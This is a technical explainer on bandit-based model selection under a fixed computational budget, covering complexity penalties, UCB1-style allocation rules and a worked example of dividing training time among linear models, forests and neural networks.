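# Bandit methods for choosing among unrelated model classes under a fixed computational budget

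## The problem of choosing among unlike models with limited computation

Model selection means choosing what kind of model to fit to a data set. Standard methods assume that one can fit every candidate and then compare the results. Bandit methods avoid this assumption by dividing a fixed amount of computation into small portions and giving each portion to a candidate that, based on the results so far, could still turn out best. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a mathematical problem about slot machines.

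Suppose a hospital group wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. It has ten million past records and is considering three models: a linear model, which weighs each recorded feature and adds up the results; a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees; and a neural network. The group has enough computing time to train only one of them on all the records, so it must decide which one to train.

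Published rankings give only a weak hint about which model will do best on a new dataset. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large comparison of models on data in table form, ranked the same models on random subsets of its datasets. With fewer than 50 datasets, the order varied widely, and occasionally a neural network or a set of boosted trees beat TabPFN, the pretrained model that ranked first on average. Since rankings based on a few dozen datasets can mislead, they don't settle much about one hospital group's records, and the group will have to train models on those records to find out.

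### Risk, and where it comes from

Let z stand for one record, and let the loss ℓ(z, f) measure how badly a function f predicts it. In the hospital case, the loss could be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss on new data, R(f) = E[ℓ(z, f)]. We can't compute the risk because we don't know the distribution that future patients will come from, but we can compute the empirical risk R̂_n(f), the average loss of f on n records we already have.

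A model class is a set of functions from which a training algorithm picks one. All linear models on forty given features form a class, and so do all random forests of 500 trees. Write R*_i for the lowest risk that any function in class i can reach, and R_0 for the lowest risk of any function whatever (statisticians call it the Bayes risk). If training on n records picks the function f_n from class i, then its excess risk splits in two:

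R(f_n) − R_0 = [R(f_n) − R*_i] + [R*_i − R_0]

The left bracket is the estimation error, which comes from picking the wrong member of the class because data is limited. The right bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to that class. More data reduces only the estimation error.

Suppose the Bayes risk is 8%, the best linear model reaches 14% error, and the best neural network reaches 9%. After a short training run, the linear model might be at 14.5% and the network at 16%. Nearly all of the linear model's excess error is approximation error, which more training cannot reduce. The network's excess is 1 point of approximation error and 7 points of estimation error, and more training can remove most of those 7. Keeping the model with the lower error at this stage would therefore mean discarding the better one.

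### The classical rule and what it costs

The classical answer to model selection goes back to work by Mallows and Akaike in the 1970s. Agarwal, Bartlett and Duchi (2012), in *Oracle inequalities for computationally adaptive model selection*, state it in two steps. First, for every class i, find the function f̂_i with the lowest empirical risk on all n records. Then keep the one with the smallest value of

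R̂_n(f̂_i) + γ_i(n)

where γ_i(n) is a complexity penalty, a bound on how far empirical risk can stray from true risk within class i.

The penalty is there because a large class can fit its training data by luck. Jamieson and Jain (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, work out the simplest case, a class with finitely many functions and a loss of 0 or 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in a class of size H has an empirical risk on n records within √(ln(2H/δ)/(2n)) of its true risk. For 1,000 functions, 10,000 records and δ = 5%, this bound is 2.3 percentage points. It rises to 3.0 points with a million functions and falls to 0.23 points with a million records, if the other values stay the same.

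If the penalties do bound the deviations, the guarantee takes a few lines. The risk of the function kept is at most its empirical risk plus its penalty. The rule picked the smallest such sum, so this is no more than the sum for any other class i. And the empirical risk of f̂_i is no more than that of the best function in class i, which in turn is at most R*_i + γ_i(n). So the risk of the function kept is at most R*_i + 2γ_i(n), whichever class i one compares it with. *Fast Rates for Estimation Error and Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection* (2008) describes this as well known: approximation error plus twice the penalty. (The paper's own concern is that such penalties are often looser than they need to be.)

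Statistically, this is about as much as one could ask for. But the first step requires a full training run for every class, including those that had no chance of being chosen. The hospital group needs three full runs and has enough computation for one. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark on biomedical tables, reports about 5,334 hours of running time for 23 models. Tuning the models' settings and refitting the winners accounted for 95% of that, but even the remaining 5% is more than 260 hours.

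### When time runs out before the data does

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) calls a learning problem small-scale if the number of examples limits it, and large-scale if computing time does. On a small-scale problem, it makes sense to use every example and train until the fit stops improving. On a large-scale problem, training may have to stop before the algorithm has found the best fit to its data, which adds an optimisation error. Accepting some of that error can be worthwhile, because a rougher fit leaves time to process more examples.

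Bottou and Bousquet held the model class fixed and compared training algorithms. When there are several classes, a faster class can also process more records than a slower one in the same amount of time. In *TabArena* (2025), another benchmark on tables, a linear model took about 47 seconds per 1,000 training samples, including tuning, while the boosted-tree system LightGBM took about 417 and the neural network RealMLP about 6,565. If these are treated as rough rates, one hour covers about 76,000 samples for the linear model, 8,600 for LightGBM and 550 for RealMLP. Yet RealMLP performed far better than the linear model, with an Elo rating (a score from head-to-head comparisons) of 1569 against 919 for the best version of the linear model.

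Under a fixed time budget, a complex class that is slow to train therefore has a larger penalty for two reasons: its penalty is higher at any given sample size, and it gets through fewer samples. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, linear classifiers that use d features have a penalty of √(d/n) and a training time proportional to d × n. On equal data, a classifier with 1,000 features has a penalty 10 times that of a classifier with 10 features. With equal training time, the larger classifier gets through only a hundredth as many samples, and its penalty is 100 times that of the smaller one. The larger class may still be the right choice, since its approximation error may be much lower. But the classical rule weighs approximation error against a penalty calculated at the same n for every class, when it should use the n each class can process in the available time.

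### Candidates that say nothing about one another

How much computation one can save depends on whether the candidate classes are related. Polynomials are an easy case because every polynomial of degree 3 is also a polynomial of degree 4 with one coefficient set to zero, so the best polynomial of degree 4 can't be worse than the best of degree 3. For nested classes like these, Agarwal and colleagues train only a small selection, roughly as many as the logarithm of the budget, and use each to represent its neighbours. The sequence of classes can even be infinite, because the penalty alone rules out every class beyond some point.

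A linear model, a random forest and a neural network have no such order. In an unstructured collection, the performance of one candidate gives no information about the performance of another, so each candidate must receive some computation. If a procedure spends its whole budget without training candidate 7, the losses it has recorded are equally consistent with candidate 7 being the worst and with it being the best by a wide margin. The procedure returns the same answer in both cases, so it is badly wrong in one of them. A budget for K candidates must therefore include at least K portions of computation, one for each candidate, and no finite budget can cover an infinite unstructured collection.

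"Unstructured" means that the selector assumes no relations among the models, even if they are in fact related. A single decision tree is more or less a random forest with one tree, and if a forest does well on some data, boosted trees are more likely to do well too. Assuming nothing is safe, but it makes no use of the relations that do exist. In their closing discussion, Agarwal and colleagues ask whether there are useful problems with some structure but less than full nesting.

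### The multi-armed bandit

A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each machine, or arm, pays random amounts around its own fixed average, which the gambler doesn't know. Each pull yields a reward and a little information about that arm only. The gambler can exploit, by pulling the arm with the best record so far, or explore, by pulling another arm to learn more about it, which usually means giving up some reward. A gambler who only exploits can end up playing a mediocre machine forever because it happened to start well.

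The usual measure of success is cumulative regret, the expected total loss from not having pulled the best arm every time. Jamieson and Jain show that it can be calculated by multiplying each arm's expected number of pulls by the gap between its average and the best arm's average, then adding the results. Suppose three machines pay 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on average, and the gambler pulls them 70, 20 and 10 times. The regret is 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 5. To keep regret low, the gambler must rarely pull inferior arms, especially the worst ones.

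Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a rule for this that fits on one line. It is called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". Pull every arm once. After that, always pull the arm with the highest index, where the index is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / s)

with t the number of pulls made on all arms together and s the number made on this one. The square root is a margin of error. It shrinks as the arm gets pulls and creeps up while the arm waits. The index is thus close to the best average the arm could plausibly have given its record, and ranking arms in this way goes by the name of optimism.

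Suppose that after 100 pulls, machine A has had 80 and averages 0.60, while machine B has had 20 and averages 0.50. The margin is √(9.21/80) = 0.34 for A and √(9.21/20) = 0.68 for B, so the indices are 0.94 and 1.18. UCB1 therefore pulls B, even though its average is lower. Rewards in this setting cannot exceed 1, so B's index is clearly too high, but the margins are crude early on and this does no harm. If B's average stays at 0.50, B gets the next 29 pulls, after which its margin is small enough that UCB1 returns to A.

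Auer and colleagues proved that, with rewards between 0 and 1, UCB1 pulls an inferior arm at most 8 ln t / gap² times in expectation after t total pulls, plus a constant of about 4. For a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 total pulls, the bound is about 9,200 pulls, or 9% of the total. For a gap of 0.3, it is about 1,000. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that logarithmic growth in t is unavoidable, so there is little left to improve beyond the constant factor.

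### Model classes as arms

In model selection, each model class is an arm. Pulling an arm gives that class one quantum of computation, a fixed unit in which its training algorithm can process some more samples. The budget is T quanta, so the game has T rounds. The goal is low risk instead of high reward, so an optimistic rule subtracts its margin from the observed loss and picks the class with the lowest result.

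The slot machine analogy fails in one respect, because pulling a machine leaves it as it was, whereas giving a quantum to a neural network also trains the network and so changes the performance being measured. A poor early result may mean that the class is poor, or only that it has had too little training, as with the network that stood at 16% before reaching 9%. UCB1's margin accounts for bad luck in the samples but not for insufficient training. Auer and colleagues end their paper by describing machines whose state changes with each play, and say they do not know whether their techniques extend to them.

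This problem arises in commercial systems. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommendation service in which every candidate model scores every request, one model's output reaches the user, and the budget allows the operator to retrain only a few models per round. Each update changes that model's later performance, so the operator has to train models that do not yet perform well while serving users with one that does.

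The idea of saving computation by comparing candidates before all the work is done is older than UCB1. In 1993 Oded Maron and Andrew Moore proposed Hoeffding races, which test candidates on more and more data and drop those that are clearly doing worse. Later work stated guarantees in terms of computation instead of sample size. Agarwal, Duchi and colleagues applied this approach to model selection in *Oracle inequalities for computationally budgeted model selection*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2011. That paper begins with a bandit algorithm for unstructured collections, followed by a search over nested classes. The 2012 version reverses the order, extends the nested case to infinitely many classes and to faster rates of learning, and keeps the bandit algorithm's selection rule unchanged.

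## Measuring the budget and bounding each candidate's risk

To compare candidates fairly, a bandit method requires the number of samples each can process in one quantum and a bound on how far each one's recorded loss may be from the lowest risk its class can reach. The number of samples can be measured by timing each candidate. The bound is harder to obtain because proven bounds are often too wide to use without adjustment.

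### From minutes to samples

A quantum can be any convenient unit of computation, such as one minute on one machine. Suppose the hospital group has a budget of T = 1,000 minutes. It times its candidates on a few thousand records and finds that in one minute the linear model can process 50,000 records, the random forest 12,000 and the neural network 10,000. These are the sampling rates n_i. Processing all ten million records would take 200 minutes with the linear model, 833 with the forest and 1,000 with the network.

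A single timing can be misleading because it includes the time spent starting up and loading data. Timing each learner on two or three sample sizes avoids this problem, since the rate can then be calculated as extra records per extra minute. It also shows which learners' training time grows faster than their sample size, and these need separate treatment.

The size of the quantum matters a little. Each of the three candidates must receive at least one quantum, so one-minute quanta commit 3 of the group's 1,000 minutes in advance, and 100-minute quanta commit 300. If quanta are very short, however, saving, reloading and evaluating a model after each one can take longer than the training.

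The theory also assumes an unlimited supply of records. The penalised risk R*_i + γ_i(T n_i) would evaluate the linear model's penalty at 50 million records, but the group has only ten million, and the linear model has used them all after 200 quanta. Further quanta could only repeat records, so it is sensible to evaluate that candidate's penalty at ten million.

### What the method assumes about the learners

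Agarwal and colleagues collect their requirements for unstructured collections under the name Assumption F. Write A(i, t) for the function that the training algorithm returns from class i after t quanta, and n for the n_i t samples it has used by then. The assumption has five parts, in which κ₁ and κ₂ are constants and ε is any positive number:

- Training time is linear: t quanta are enough for n_i t samples, whatever t is.
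- The empirical risk of the trained function is close to its risk: P(|R̂_n(A(i, t)) − R(A(i, t))| > γ_i(n) + κ₂ε) ≤ κ₁ exp(−4nε²).
- Training comes close to the best fit: the empirical risk of A(i, t) is at most γ_i(n) above the lowest in the class.
- The penalty shrinks at a known rate: γ_i(n) ≤ c_i n^(−α_i), for some α_i above 0.
- For any function f chosen before seeing the data, P(|R̂_n(f) − R(f)| > κ₂ε) ≤ κ₁ exp(−4nε²).

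The fifth part differs from the second only in omitting the penalty, which is unnecessary for a function chosen in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the fifth part with κ₁ = 2 and κ₂ = √2. In the fourth part, if the exponent α_i is ½, using a hundred times as many samples cuts the penalty to a tenth.

Together these parts pin down the quantity that matters. With high probability,

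R*_i − γ_i(n) − κ₂ε ≤ R̂_n(A(i, t)) ≤ R*_i + γ_i(n) + κ₂ε

The left half holds because no function in the class has a risk below R*_i, and the trained function's empirical risk is within γ_i(n) + κ₂ε of its risk. The right half holds because the best function in the class does not depend on the data, so its empirical risk is at most R*_i + κ₂ε, and the trained function's empirical risk is at most γ_i(n) above that. The recorded training loss is therefore within a known distance of R*_i, even when the trained function is still far from the best one.

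Stochastic gradient descent meets these conditions when the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is also a global one. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights after each record, takes the same time for each one, and can resume where it stopped. Agarwal and colleagues consider a linear classifier with d features, whose weight vector has length at most r and whose records have typical length X. Getting within γ of the best fit takes time of at most 4r²X²d/γ². Setting γ to the penalty for this class, 2rX/√n, reduces this bound to d × n, so a single pass over the n records is enough for the accuracy that Assumption F requires.

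Logistic regression qualifies for the same reasons. A neural network qualifies only partly. It can also train on a few records at a time and resume later, but its loss is not convex, so training is not guaranteed to end near the best fit. If training settles on a poor solution, the selector will count the resulting error against the model class.

### Learners that have to start again

A random forest can't simply resume training when the sample grows, because new records may change a tree's first split and, with it, every split below. The usual practice is to rebuild the forest on the larger sample, but doing this after every quantum would take far too much computation. If the sample grows by the same amount each time and computation is proportional to sample size, 100 training runs take 50.5 times as much computation as the last run alone.

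The remedy is to let the sample grow by a constant factor r, so that the runs use b, br, br² and so on up to br^k records. Sabharwal, Samulowitz and Tesauro (2016), in *Selecting Near-Optimal Learners via Incremental Data Allocation*, work out the total. Let C be the cost of the last run. If cost grows at least linearly, the run before it cost at most C/r, the one before that at most C/r², and so on back to the first. The total is therefore less than

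C × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + …) = C × r/(r − 1)

This comes to twice the last run for r = 2 and three times for r = 1.5. In their experiments with 41 classifiers, Sabharwal and colleagues used r = 1.5 and a starting size of 500, which after rounding gave eleven sizes between 500 and 38,500. These add up to 115,000 records, 2.99 times the largest size.

A small r means more repeated work, and a large r can leave a candidate waiting a long time for its next run. If computation grows linearly with the number of samples, a candidate that has received t quanta has a model trained on between (r − 1)/r² and (r − 1)/r of the samples that one uninterrupted run would have used. For doubling, that is between a quarter and a half. The lower bound is highest at r = 2, so doubling is the safest choice when it isn't known when the quanta will stop. Agarwal and colleagues use the same method for an unknown total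 budget. They start with a budget of 1, double it whenever computation remains, and find that the last round accounts for at least a quarter of the total.

Learners whose training time grows faster with sample size, such as many kernel methods, waste an even smaller share of their computation on the earlier runs. If training time is quadratic, repeatedly doubling the sample takes only a third more computation than the last run alone. But these learners violate the first part of Assumption F, because four times the computation covers only twice the sample. A cautious fix is to set n_i to the number of samples the learner could process with the whole budget, divided by T. This value is correct at the end of the budget and too low before then.

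### How large the penalty is

The oldest general penalty is based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with p features have VC dimension p + 1. The penalty is √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, it is 0.1, or 10 percentage points of error.

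That figure is less solid than it looks. When Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, state the VC bound, they put a constant in front of the square root and leave its value open. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a version with every constant filled in:

√(8 ln(2((2n)^d + 1)/δ) / n)

For the same d and n, and a failure probability δ of 5%, the bound is 0.89. This is nearly worthless because no error rate can exceed 1, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1.2 million records. The formula has to hold for every data distribution, including very awkward ones, and typical deviations are much smaller. So √(d/n) is a reasonable guide to how the penalty changes with d and n, but its value is not a guaranteed bound.

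Rademacher complexity more directly measures how well a class can fit noise. To calculate it, we replace the true labels with coin flips, find the function in the class that agrees with them best, and average the agreement over many sets of flips. The penalty 2rX/√n for linear classifiers comes from this calculation. With weights of length at most 5, records of length 1 and n = 10,000, the penalty is also 0.1, but it stays the same whether the records have a hundred features or a hundred thousand. Bartlett and Mendelson show that penalties based on Rademacher complexity are never much worse than VC penalties and can be considerably better.

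Some classes have no usable penalty until the user restricts them. Decision trees of unlimited depth can label any number of distinct points in any way, so their VC dimension is infinite. For such a class, Seldin proves that at every sample size there is some distribution for which the largest gap between risk and empirical risk averages at least 0.25. No valid penalty can then shrink to zero, so the fourth part of Assumption F fails. Capping the depth solves this. A tree of depth D with fixed yes-or-no questions has 2^D leaves, which can be labeled in 2^(2^D) ways. At 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the bound for finite classes then gives a penalty of 0.036 for depth 5 and 0.19 for depth 10. If the algorithm also chooses the questions, the class is larger and the penalty is higher.

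The VC penalty is too large to be useful for large neural networks. A network with a VC dimension of one million would have a penalty of √(1,000,000/10,000,000) = 0.32 even with all ten million hospital records.

### Why a held-out interval can't replace the penalty

Testing a model on held-out records gives a much tighter estimate of its risk. Because these records played no part in training or choosing the model, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a complexity penalty. The margin is the one for a finite class of size 1, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 held-out records and δ = 5%, that is 0.014, a seventh of the VC penalty of 0.1.

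But the interval bounds the risk of the model as it stands, and an optimistic rule needs a lower bound on R*_i.

In the earlier example, the linear model and the network have error rates of 14.5% and 16% after a short run, and 14% and 9% at best. Subtracting 1.4 points from the short-run rates gives lower limits of 13.1% and 14.6%, so the next quantum goes to the linear model. More training moves the linear model's error towards 14% and its lower limit towards 12.6%. The network's limit stays at 14.6% because it gets no more training. The rule therefore never selects the network again, although the network's class can reach an error rate 5 points lower.

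Making the interval valid for many models at once does not help. Three candidates with up to 1,000 quanta each could produce 3,000 models, but covering all of them widens the interval only to 2.4 points, so the network still loses.

A valid lower bound on R*_i has to allow for what training has yet to achieve. Rearranging the inequality that followed from Assumption F gives one:

R*_i ≥ R̂_n(A(i, t)) − γ_i(n) − κ₂ε

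Here R̂_n is the loss on the training samples. Starting from the held-out error instead requires subtracting the penalty twice, because the trained function's risk can exceed R*_i by up to 2γ_i(n) + 2κ₂ε.

If the algorithm finds the exact best fit to its training data, the penalty is unnecessary. The lowest training error in the class can't be higher than the training error of the class's best function, which is within the Hoeffding margin of R*_i. So training error minus a small margin is an optimistic estimate of R*_i. Agarwal and colleagues still subtract γ_i(n) in their selection index because their assumption lets training stop that far from the best fit.

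Sabharwal and colleagues use training accuracy as one bound on a classifier's performance and project a second bound from its learning curve. On a Higgs boson dataset, training all 41 classifiers in full took 49,905 seconds. Their method took 17,186 seconds with the projected bound alone and 2,001 with both. The training bound is weak for learners that fit their training data perfectly whether or not they predict well. A fully grown decision tree, for example, can have zero training error at every sample size, which keeps its optimistic error estimate at zero.

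### Penalties that adapt to the data

Hoeffding's inequality makes the same allowance for every function, however steady its losses are. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace the worst case with the variance V that the losses actually show. With probability 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the empirical risk of a fixed function by no more than

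√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

A model that is wrong on 9% of records has a loss variance of about 0.08. On 10,000 held-out records with δ = 5%, the formula gives a margin of 0.0086, compared with 0.0122 from the one-sided Hoeffding bound. At an error rate of 1%, the formula's margin is 0.0036. With few records, the second term dominates and the advantage disappears. On 100 records, the margin for the model with 9% error is 0.165, compared with 0.122 from Hoeffding.

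That bound still applies to only one fixed function, so it cannot replace the penalty either. Maurer and Pontil also prove a version that holds for every function in a class at once. For a VC dimension of 100 and an error rate of 9%, this version gives 0.068 at a million records, compared with 0.108 for Seldin's VC bound. At 10,000 records, the Maurer and Pontil bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

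One can also estimate the Rademacher complexity itself from the data. Bartlett and Mendelson show that one sample and one set of coin flips are enough. With 10,000 records, the estimate is within about 0.054 of the true value with 95% confidence. They add that theoretical and experimental evidence suggests no fixed penalty is effective on every problem. However, finding the function that best fits the coin flips means optimising over the whole class, which takes about as much work as training on the real labels and is hard to do exactly for most interesting classes. A selector that did this for each candidate would use much of its budget fitting coin flips.

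Agarwal and colleagues would like to use data-dependent penalties but say that fitting them into their procedures appears somewhat difficult. One obstacle is that the definition of penalised risk contains γ_i(T n_i), the penalty at the sample size a class would reach with the entire budget. A formula such as √(d/n) gives that value at the start, but a data-dependent penalty can be computed only for the samples already seen.

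A rough compromise is to keep the shape c_i n^(−½) and set c_i by measurement. If the network trained on 10,000 records has 6% error on the training data and 16% on held-out data, the 10-point gap suggests a c_i of about 10, and hence a penalty of 0.3 points at ten million records. This penalty is no longer guaranteed to hold, since an observed gap is not an upper bound on future gaps, but for a large network it is still far more informative than 0.32.

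### Signs that the penalty is wrong

When the penalties are too small, the selector is overconfident and gives one candidate nearly every quantum after the first few rounds, while the others stay at one or two. If the user shuffles the records and repeats the run, a different candidate may win by just as much, which is a strong sign that early luck determined the result.

If the penalties are too large, the losses hardly affect the allocation. The next quantum nearly always goes to the candidate with the fewest samples relative to its complexity, so the budget is divided much as if the shares had been fixed in advance. Many negative lower bounds are a sign of this problem, since an error rate cannot be negative. With the 0.89 penalty, every training error below 89% produces a negative bound.

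The margin consists of γ_i plus an allowance for chance, and Agarwal and colleagues work out what happens when that allowance is the wrong size. If the user multiplies it by m, the probability that an inferior class gets more computation than their theorem permits is of order T^(3 − 4m²) K^(−4m²). This is 1/(T K⁴) at m = 1, but T²/K at m = ½, which guarantees nothing. The power of T is positive when m is below about 0.87. A larger allowance is safer, but it permits more computation for inferior classes. For α_i = ½, doubling the margin quadruples the computation permitted for each one.

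A wrong penalty can also change which class counts as best. Suppose the hospital group had only 100 minutes, enough for five million records with the linear model and one million with the network. The linear model on forty features has a VC dimension of 41, and we can take the network's to be 100, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic simple. With √(d/n), the penalised risks are 14.3% for the linear model and 10.0% for the network. With Seldin's constants, they are 17.3% and 19.8%. A selector using Seldin's constants would therefore steer computation towards the linear model, which is the best class under that penalty. Nothing in the run would look odd, so it helps to compute the penalised risks under both formulas beforehand, with guesses for R*_i, to see whether the order depends on the constants.

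### When the candidates are nested after all

Before starting, the user should check whether some of the candidate classes form a nested sequence, in which each class contains the one before it, because a nested sequence needs far fewer training runs. The check requires no training. For example, linear classifiers that use the first 10 features, the first 11, the first 12 and so on are nested, but a classifier on features 1 to 20 and another on features 21 to 40 are not.

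Agarwal and colleagues call their small selection from a nested sequence a coarse grid. They first compute the smallest class's penalty, including the allowance for chance. The grid contains the largest class whose penalty is at most that amount, the largest whose penalty is at most twice that amount, and so on, doubling the limit each time. They give each class in the grid an equal share of the budget and choose the one with the lowest sum of empirical risk and penalty.

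Skipping the classes in between does little harm, because the next larger class in the grid contains every function in the skipped one and its penalty is at most double. In the linear example, both the penalty and the training time rise with the number of features, so the grid is roughly 10, 20, 40 and so on. Eleven classes are enough to cover the more than ten thousand between 10 and 10,240 features.

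The size of the grid depends on where the penalty alone starts to rule classes out. Let B be an upper bound on R*_1, the lowest risk in the smallest class, and let n_1(T) be the number of samples that class could process with the whole budget. The required number of classes is

s = ⌈log₂(1 + B n_1(T))⌉ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding up. By then the penalty has doubled so often that it exceeds the whole penalised risk of the smallest class. For B = 1 and a million samples, s is 22. Doubling the budget adds about one class.

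Their Theorem 1 states what this achieves. Write n_i(T/s) for the samples that class i can process with its share. For any m > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2κ₁e^(−m), the function f that the procedure returns satisfies

R(f) ≤ min over i of { R*_i + 4γ_i(n_i(T/s)) + κ₂√(8(m + ln s)/n_i(T/s)) }

Statisticians call this an oracle inequality because it compares the procedure with an oracle that knows the best class and gives it the whole budget. The oracle's bound is R*_i + γ_i(n_i(T)) + κ₂√(m/n_i(T)), at the best i. The procedure's bound is larger because it evaluates the penalty at 1/s of the budget and multiplies the result by 4. If the penalty falls with the square root of the sample size and s is 22, the procedure's penalty term is about 19 times the oracle's. That increase is large if the oracle's penalty is 1 point but tolerable if it is 0.1. For comparison, dividing the budget equally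 among ten thousand nested classes would multiply the penalty by 100 before counting any constants.

Real collections often mix families, such as a nested sequence of linear models, another of trees with increasing depth, and a few networks. Agarwal and colleagues note that one can run their bandit algorithm on a coarse grid instead of the full nested sequence, so that s replaces K in the guarantees. It seems reasonable to do the same within each nested family and treat all the remaining classes as an unstructured collection, though their theorems do not cover that mixture. For example, ten grid classes of linear models, five of trees and three networks would make 18 candidates, and the bandit would start by giving each of them one quantum.

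## Allocating computation round by round

Once each class has had its first quantum, the bandit method chooses which class to train next, round after round, until the budget runs out. Agarwal and colleagues train the class whose penalised risk could plausibly be lowest. This rule is optimistic, like UCB1, but it uses lower confidence bounds, as does the version for losses in *Online Learning* (2019).

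### The algorithm

The procedure, Algorithm 3 in the 2012 paper, requires the budget T, the sampling rates n_i and the penalty functions γ_i. It has four steps:

1. Give each of the K classes one quantum, so that class i trains on n_i samples.
2. In each round t from K + 1 to T, compute an index for every class.
3. Give the quantum for that round to the class with the lowest index, which then trains on another n_i samples.
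4. After round T, return the class that has received the most quanta.

The index of class i is

R̂_n(A(i, s)) − γ_i(n) − √(log K / n) + γ_i(T n_i) − √(log t / n)

where s is the number of quanta the class has received, n = n_i s is the number of samples it has processed, A(i, s) is its current model, and log is the natural logarithm.

Step 4 uses the quanta rather than the index because the indices are all about the same by the end. A class whose index is below the others keeps receiving quanta until its index has risen to their level. The classes differ in how much training they needed to reach that level.

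### What each term does

The empirical risk R̂_n is the loss recorded so far, and it directs computation towards classes that are doing well. The three negative terms create exploration and come from the earlier lower bound, R*_i ≥ R̂_n − γ_i(n) − κ₂ε, with the two logarithmic terms replacing κ₂ε. The penalty γ_i(n) accounts for how far the training loss of a class this complex can be from R*_i. The log K term accounts for the number of classes, since more classes make it more likely that at least one has a misleading sample. The log t term does the same for the number of rounds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the margin in the ordinary bandit problem in the same way, as a high-probability bound on the estimation error.

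All three terms are large when n is small, so a class with little training is judged optimistically. As in UCB1, the log t term keeps growing while a class is not selected, so no class is permanently excluded. But the growth is slow, and √(log t) rises only from 2.15 to 2.63 between rounds 100 and 1,000.

The positive term, γ_i(T n_i), is the complexity penalty that class i would still have after receiving the whole budget, and it stays the same throughout the run. Including it makes the index an optimistic estimate of the penalised risk R*_i + γ_i(T n_i). Without it, the rule would search for the class with the lowest R*_i, even if the budget were far too small to train that class properly.

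The printed algorithm omits the constant κ₂ from its margins, which are κ₂√(log K / n) and κ₂√(log T / n) in the proof. In the 2011 version, Agarwal and colleagues note that κ₂ is of the same order as the largest possible loss, so it has the same units as the loss. If a model predicts length of stay, for example, switching from days to hours multiplies every loss by 24. Without κ₂, the margins would stay the same, so the change of units alone would change the allocation. An implementation should therefore include κ₂ in both margins.

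Another, smaller discrepancy is that the 2012 box has log t where the proof and the 2011 box have log T. The two terms are equal in the last round, but log t gives slightly less exploration before then.

### A worked example

Suppose T = 1,000 and there are three classes with penalty γ = √(d/n). Class A is simple and quick to train, and class C is complex and slow. We set κ₂ = 1 and assume that each class's empirical risk always equals its R*_i, which removes all noise.

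| Class | Samples per quantum, n_i | d | R*_i | Penalised risk, P_i | Margin after one quantum, w_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.252 | 0.108 |
| B | 1,000 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.186 | 0.316 |
| C | 250 | 160 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 1.033 |

C has the lowest penalised risk, although its penalty at the full budget is 2.5 percentage points and B's is only 0.6.

Every negative term in the index shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At the end of the run, the index of a class with s_i quanta is therefore

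P_i − w_i/√s_i, where w_i = (√d_i + √(log 3) + √(log 1,000))/√n_i = (√d_i + 3.68)/√n_i

Since the rule always raises the lowest index, the indices finish at a common value V. Solving for the number of quanta gives

s_i = (w_i/(P_i − V))²

The three numbers add up to 1,000 at only one value of V, about 0.142, which we find by trial and error. A receives 1 quantum, B about 50 and C about 949. The formula gives 0.97 for A, but every class gets at least one quantum. As a check, B has processed 50,000 samples after 50 quanta, and its index is 0.180 − 0.028 − 0.005 + 0.006 − 0.012, or about 0.142 using unrounded terms.

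Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, justify this kind of calculation for UCB1. They compare the algorithm with a noise-free version in which all arms have the same index. They prove that, with normally distributed noise, the number of times UCB1 pulls each arm is close to the noise-free number in long enough runs. The two numbers were nearly equal in their simulations with two arms and 3,000 rounds. They expect the approach to extend to other index rules but have not proved it for one with complexity penalties, so the figures here are approximations.

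After one quantum each, the indices are 0.17 for A, −0.08 for B and −0.77 for C. C gets the next 12 quanta before B gets its second, and A never gets another. A negative lower bound on an error rate is useless as an estimate, but it still ranks the classes, and at this stage the ranking depends almost entirely on the margins.

### When the complex class is not worth it

If C's R* is 0.22 instead of 0.15 and nothing else changes, C's penalised risk becomes 0.245 and B is the best class by nearly 6 points. The same calculation gives V = 0.175, with 2 quanta for A, about 782 for B and about 216 for C. C is clearly inferior to B but still receives more than a fifth of the budget. It also receives most of the early budget, with 73 of the first 100 quanta, and B's total does not catch up with C's until about round 290.

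Ruling out C takes a lot of computation because C is complex and slow. A class with the same penalised risk of 0.245 but the complexity and speed of A would need about 2 quanta to reach the same index. C needs 91 times as many because its complexity requires 5.7 times as many samples, and each sample takes 16 times as long to process.

Optimism therefore favours complex classes that need a lot of computation. This is what we want when such a class is good. In the first version of the example, C ended up with 95% of the budget, and exploring the other two classes used only 51 quanta. But if the class is poor, it takes hundreds of quanta to establish that.

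The figure of 216 may be too low, because the empirical risk of a complex class tends to be below R*_i, which makes its index look even better. If every class's empirical risk were below R*_i by half the current penalty, C would take about 360 quanta.

This calculation is worth doing before using any of the budget, with guesses for R*_i. If one model class would use a large share of the budget even if it performs poorly, the user can restrict it, for example by capping tree depth, or leave it out.

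### Widening or narrowing the margin

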